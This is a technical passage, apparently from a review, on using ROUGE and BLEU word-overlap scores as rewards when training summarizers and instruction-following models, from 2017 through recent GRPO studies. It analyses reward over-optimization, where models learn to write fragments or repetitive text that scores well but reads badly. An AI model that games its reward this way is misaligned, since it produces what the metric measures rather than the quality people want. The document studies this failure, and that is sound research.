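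$$\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.80/500}\approx 0.99$$

In this example, ROUGE ranks the systems almost perfectly and still contains no information about which of a single system's summaries are better.

In self-critical training, each update compares two summaries of the same article from the same network, one sampled and one decoded greedily. The reward has to indicate which is better. If ROUGE can't distinguish the better summary from the worse, the update is as likely to reinforce either one.

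None of these studies measured how well ROUGE and human judges agree on two samples from the same network for the same article. The Stanford correlations for single systems compare summaries of different articles, and some articles are harder to match than others. The audit's rank correlations seem closer. With three extractive systems and no ties, comparing two rankings can only give −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, so values such as 0.45 must be averages over many rankings, presumably one per article. A value of 0.3 means that ROUGE and the judges agreed on about 65% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. But these pairs came from different systems, and two samples from the same network are usually more alike and harder to rank.

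Some of ROUGE's errors are systematic, and this is a more serious problem than its 65% accuracy. ROUGE tends to favour longer summaries, and it can favour fragments made of likely words, so more training on it produces more of both. If the errors were random, being right 65% of the time could be enough, because random errors slow training without changing its direction. Böhm and colleagues blame ROUGE's weakness at judging single summaries for misleading the training, but noise in the reward would not do that on its own.

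Systematic errors also undermine the defence of ROUGE at the level of whole systems. *SummEval (2020)* notes a 2019 finding by Peyrard that automatic metrics largely agree on the weaker summaries of older systems but diverge on higher-scoring ones. The strong correlations of 2005 to 2007 came from extractive systems, which could not learn to write high-scoring fragments. Once the systems being compared included networks trained on ROUGE, average scores could mislead as badly as scores for single summaries. Scialom and colleagues' ROUGE-trained network had the highest average ROUGE-1 of the seven they rated and by far the lowest readability.

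## Since 2020: word-overlap rewards on pretrained language models

The summarizers of 2017 learned most of their English from news articles and the matching reference summaries. Later summarizers usually start from a pretrained language model, a network already trained to predict the next word in a very large collection of general text, so they can write fluent sentences before they are trained to summarize. An overlap reward might do less harm to such a model, because it would rarely sample high-scoring fragments and so would rarely be rewarded for them. Or the harm might only take longer, since a policy gradient can make a rare output common if it keeps scoring above the baseline.

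### Picking the summary with the highest ROUGE score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used ROUGE to choose among a fluent model's summaries, without training the model on ROUGE. They had fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to summarize Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as references. The model wrote $N$ summaries of each post, and the group kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Labelers then compared the chosen summaries with the references. The group repeated the procedure with three reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two summaries people will prefer. Böhm and colleagues had trained a similar score on human grades in 2019.

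A larger $N$ means stronger selection, and the experiment used values up to 2,048. As $N$ grew, people's preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked early and then fell. With the learned reward models, it peaked later and substantially higher, then fell more slowly. ROUGE did worse even though it was computed using the reference summary of each post, while the reward models used only the post and the candidate.

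Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often ROUGE matches people's judgments of which of two summaries from the same model is better, which the studies of 2018 and 2019 had not done. For the model in this experiment, ROUGE matched a labeler's choice on 57.7% of pairs, while two labelers agreed with each other on 68.6%. When the summaries came from a model already trained on human preferences, ROUGE's rate dropped to 49.9%, no better than guessing. On CNN/Daily Mail it was 55.2%, lower than the 62.4% achieved by choosing the longer summary.

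Random error alone would not make the preference fall. Suppose ROUGE and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\text{agreement on pairs} = \frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{average gain in quality} = \rho\,e_N$$

where $e_N$ is the average of the highest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and the gain is in standard deviations. Agreement of 57.7% implies a $\rho$ of about 0.24. Picking the best of 8 summaries ($e_8=1.42$) then improves quality by about 0.3 standard deviations, and picking the best of 2,048 ($e_{2048}=3.44$) by about 0.8. The gain slows but never reverses. If the measured decline is real, the very highest-scoring summaries must have been worse than those that merely scored well, so ROUGE was making systematic errors even on fluent text.

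The experiment doesn't show that these errors were broken sentences. Selection can only choose among summaries the model already writes. If one sample in a million contained scraps like those in the Jenson Button summary, they would appear among the 2,048 samples for at most 0.2% of posts. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit because it changes the model itself. With the learned rewards, Stiennon and colleagues found that selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, though reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point. They don't report using reinforcement learning to train a model on ROUGE.

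### New ratings of the older systems

*SummEval*, also from 2020, evaluated summaries from the earlier generation of systems in a single human study. It asked judges to read the article first and then grade each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. According to *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021), the study covered 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles and 17 sources of summaries: 13 abstractive systems, three extractive ones and the first three sentences of the article. Three experts graded every summary. According to *WIDAR* (2022), five crowd workers also graded each one, and each article had 11 reference summaries.

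The scheme usefully splits readability into fluency, the quality of individual sentences, and coherence, how well the sentences work together. But the systems also differed in architecture, training and summary length, so a gap between those trained on ROUGE and the rest could not be attributed to the reward alone. The four grades can also be hard to apply. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), which evaluates summaries in several languages, tried the scheme, found almost no agreement between annotators, and kept only coherence and consistency.

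Pretrained models also made it more common for the better summary to have the lower ROUGE score. Goyal and colleagues found in 2022 that people preferred news summaries by GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, to summaries with higher ROUGE scores. Such results show that ROUGE undervalues good summaries worded differently from the reference, but not what happens to a fluent model when ROUGE is its reward.

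### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Most of the recent experiments that do train on an overlap score use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model writes a group of outputs, and each output $y_i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This is a policy gradient with the group's average as the baseline. Researchers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a safeguard that the likelihood term in the 2017 mixed objective partly anticipated.

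Dividing by $\sigma$ can make small differences in ROUGE count as much as large ones. Four outputs with scores of 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 get weights of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as outputs with scores of 20, 30, 40 and 50. In self-critical training, the weights in the first case would be a hundred times smaller than in the second. GRPO can therefore learn from tiny gains in ROUGE, even meaningless ones.

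Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used this method with BLEU as the reward. The task was following general instructions, many of them writing tasks, rather than summarization. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they picked the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They compared BLEU with a learned reward model of 8 billion parameters, with random rewards, and with ordinary likelihood training on the reference answers. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge:

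| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Likelihood | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The starting Llama model had already been through likelihood training on the full pool, because it had little prior ability to follow instructions. Training on BLEU improved all three models. Compared with the learned reward, BLEU did almost as well on one model, clearly worse on another and slightly better on the third. The random rewards helped little or hurt, so the gains from BLEU were not just a side effect of GRPO.

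Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models trained on BLEU and on the learned reward, without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the learned-reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. The answers were roughly comparable, with no sign of the collapse that raters saw in 2017. But nobody compared the BLEU model's answers with the starting model's.

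BLEU also predicted human preferences surprisingly well. On 889 prompts where users had chosen between two chatbots' answers, BLEU with five reference answers matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters matched them 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6%), and always choosing the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU when each had a single reference.

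Stiennon and colleagues found only 57.7% for ROUGE, but their comparisons were different. The chatbots' answers generally came from two different models, and it's easier to tell a strong model's answer from a weak one's than to rank two samples from the same model. The references were also better than Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. With references from a weak half-billion-parameter model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%, lower than that of always choosing the longer answer. GRPO compares samples from one model, so 74.2% probably overstates how reliable the reward was during training.

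### Why BLEU may have done less damage

BLEU rewards scattered matches less than ROUGE-1 does. If an output and a reference have 100 words each, with 50 matching words, 25 matching pairs, 15 matching triples and 10 matching runs of four, ROUGE-1 is 50.0 and BLEU is 21.1. Adding another matching word that isn't part of a longer match raises ROUGE-1 to 50.7 but lowers BLEU to 21.0, because the word also adds an unmatched pair, triple and run of four. If the new word completes a matching run of four, BLEU rises to 22.1.

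This gives BLEU some protection against stray words, at least when the output is no shorter than the reference. But it can't be the whole explanation, because CIDEr also counts sequences of up to four words, and captioning networks trained on it still learned to end captions after "with a".

The training was also short. Each update used eight answers to each of four prompts, so one pass through the 5,000 prompts took 1,250 updates. The experiment can't rule out that the sentences of an initially fluent model would deteriorate after many more updates. Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better algorithms for succeeding where earlier BLEU training had failed, but they didn't vary these separately enough to show which mattered most.

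As a side effect of BLEU training, 51.6% of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers and 27.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's began with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. The models trained on the learned reward often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues reasonably doubt that the BLEU model was exploiting its reward, since "Certainly!" rarely matched the references. They think GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from pretraining, which would fit the credit assignment problem.

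### ROUGE-L as the only task reward

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, come closer to repeating the 2017 comparison. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with GRPO, using ROUGE-L as the only reward apart from a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The models wrote long answers to open-ended questions and instructions rather than summaries.

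The same models also trained on BERTScore, on a learned reward model that tended to produce very long answers, and on PrefBERT, a small network that Li, Chang and colleagues had trained on human grades of answers. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5. Four of the authors also graded answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, leaving out the learned reward model:

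| Training | GPT-4 grade | Human grade | Repeated word pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 4.69% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 8.59% | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 4.55% | 180 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.34% | 258 |
| Likelihood | 2.59 | 1.93 | 8.29% | 146 |

GPT-4 graded the ROUGE model slightly lower than the starting model, while people graded it slightly higher, according to the reported averages. But the human averages contain an error, because PrefBERT's overall grade of 3.36 is lower than its grades on all three test datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), which is impossible for an average. Each dataset supplied 50 prompts, so the overall grade should be the plain average of the three, which is 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.27 for the starting model and 3.20 for the ROUGE model. The safest reading is that people saw no clear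 difference between the ROUGE model and the starting model.

This result is very different from the one in 2017. The new grades covered overall quality, including accuracy and completeness, so a small loss of readability might not show in them. But summaries like the one about Jenson Button would surely have lowered them.

The model became more repetitive, with the share of repeated word pairs nearly doubling even though the answers got slightly shorter. This is better evidence that ROUGE training can cause repetition than the 2019 CNN/Daily Mail figures, which did not include a model from before ROUGE training. It is not conclusive, because likelihood training on the same references raised repetition almost as much. The references themselves may have made both models more repetitive.

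The references may also explain much of the damage to the smaller model, whose GPT-4 grade fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE training and to 2.57 with likelihood training. About a third of the training prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and many of the answers there are casual or wrong. A model that imitates them more closely, by either method, will get lower grades from GPT-4. But the ROUGE reward seems to have done some harm of its own on the dataset with references written by an OpenAI model. There the smaller model's grade fell from 3.44 to 3.33 with likelihood training and to 3.04 with ROUGE training.

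Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that the ROUGE signal was too weak, citing a rise of only 0.05 in the reward during training. On the usual scale that is 5 points, more than the 3.59 points of ROUGE-L that the ROUGE-only summarizer gained in 2017. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the texts differ, but a 5-point rise suggests that the model learned something. GRPO also rescales small differences in reward. More likely, the reward was a poor guide to which answer was better.

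### ROUGE and its replacements in recent summarization work

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, did use GRPO with a ROUGE reward to train a summarizer. Their model, with half a billion parameters, summarized groups of news articles (Multi-News) or wrote the related-work paragraph of a scientific paper from the abstracts of the papers it cites (Multi-XScience). The reward combined the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with a reward for the right length,

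$$R_{\text{len}}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|L-L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

where $L$ is the summary's length and $L^*$ the target. A summary of the right length earns 1 and one that is twice as long earns 0.37. In early trials without firm length control, summaries had grown to as much as five times the target. Training also included a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Their main proposal was a further reward for covering the right topics. A larger language model lists the topics of each source document and of the summary, and software compares the two lists by meaning. Each cell gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L:

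| Training | Multi-News | Multi-XScience |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.22 / 7.28 / 15.03 | 25.05 / 4.16 / 13.47 |
| Likelihood | 43.24 / 14.28 / 20.51 | 33.61 / 9.25 / 18.28 |
| ROUGE and length | 41.43 / 12.70 / 19.19 | 35.20 / 8.32 / 18.07 |
| ROUGE, length and topics | 43.51 / 14.31 / 21.55 | 36.16 / 8.96 / 18.15 |

On the news articles, training on ROUGE produced lower ROUGE scores than training on likelihood, the reverse of the 2017 result. This is probably because the models had different starting points. The 2017 network had already learned the references' style from likelihood training, but this model went straight from general instruction-following training to the ROUGE reward and had to find that style by trial and error. On Multi-XScience, the ROUGE model scored higher than the likelihood model on ROUGE-1 but lower on ROUGE-2. Scialom and colleagues' unreadable summarizer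 showed the same pattern in 2019, though here the different starting point could also be the cause.

Nobody checked whether the prose got worse. GPT-4.1 compared summaries from four of the models, but not from the one trained only on ROUGE and length. It preferred the model trained on all three rewards to the likelihood model in 71% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the order of the summaries. People graded the quality of the topic lists but not the summaries, though two authors read 200 summaries from the reinforcement-trained models and found none that kept repeating topic words. Over 3% of the likelihood model's outputs were long, repetitive failures, so likelihood training was the less stable method in this case.

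Other recent work doesn't use ROUGE to train a model's wording, or drops it from the reward. *LexLattice* (2026) rewards the average of three ROUGE scores, much as BanditSum did in 2018, but its network only chooses paragraphs from the document, so it can't write a broken sentence. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues use ROUGE to choose between prompts for a model with fixed parameters. They score brevity separately because the prompts with higher ROUGE scores tended to give longer summaries.

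*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) trains a model without reference summaries, towards the outputs that would be chosen by consensus among its own samples. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, this raised a Llama model's ROUGE-L from 36.1 to 41.9, but a Mistral model's only from 23.0 to 24.3. When the Llama model judged its own outputs instead, its score fell to 22.9. Because the reward did not compare the summaries with the references, a higher ROUGE score is somewhat better evidence of improvement here than in 2017, but it is still weak evidence of readability.

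Some summaries are written for another program to read. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of 2 billion parameters to condense the long histories that AI agents build up while searching the web or writing code. During training, software hides half of the original history, and a second model tries to restore it from the summary and what remains visible. A third model grades the restored text for how much it recovers and how much it makes up. The reward is this grade minus a penalty for length. On a test of real programming problems, an agent solved 59% with these summaries, 51% with summaries from the same model without this training, and 63% with the full history. The reward measures whether information survives, so a summary could score well without being pleasant for a person to read.

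### How later papers retell the 2017 experiment

Later papers tend to cite only part of the 2017 result. Stiennon and colleagues cite it as a case of over-optimization, in which pushing a reward too far makes the output worse. That describes the ROUGE-only model fairly, but they leave out the mixed model, which got the best human grades of the three. Raters in the 2017 experiment also graded only the finished models, so nobody knows whether the summaries got better before they got worse, which is the pattern Stiennon and colleagues found with selection.

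Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that their ROUGE-trained model did well on some measures because reinforcement learning can discover more effective ways of writing. They cite Paulus and colleagues in support but leave out the loss of readability found in that work. The 2017 ratings support the claim only for the mixed model.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, gives a fuller account. He argues that researchers working on reward models have lost touch with older research on evaluation metrics, and he recalls that overlap rewards produced "non-fluent language that maximizes reward scores". He also describes two repairs, mixing in likelihood training and designing additional rewards. Paulus and colleagues had published the failure and the mixed objective in the same paper, but Gehrmann's examples of the repairs date from 2018, which could give the impression that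 the mixed objective came a year after the failure.

Gehrmann also writes that rewards based on meaning greatly reduced the problem, citing Scialom and colleagues among others. But extra likelihood training may also have helped keep their question-based models readable.

Chang and colleagues make a smaller error when they describe MIXER as optimizing BLEU through a mixed objective. MIXER no longer used the likelihood loss by the end of training, and its main reward for headline generation was ROUGE-2.
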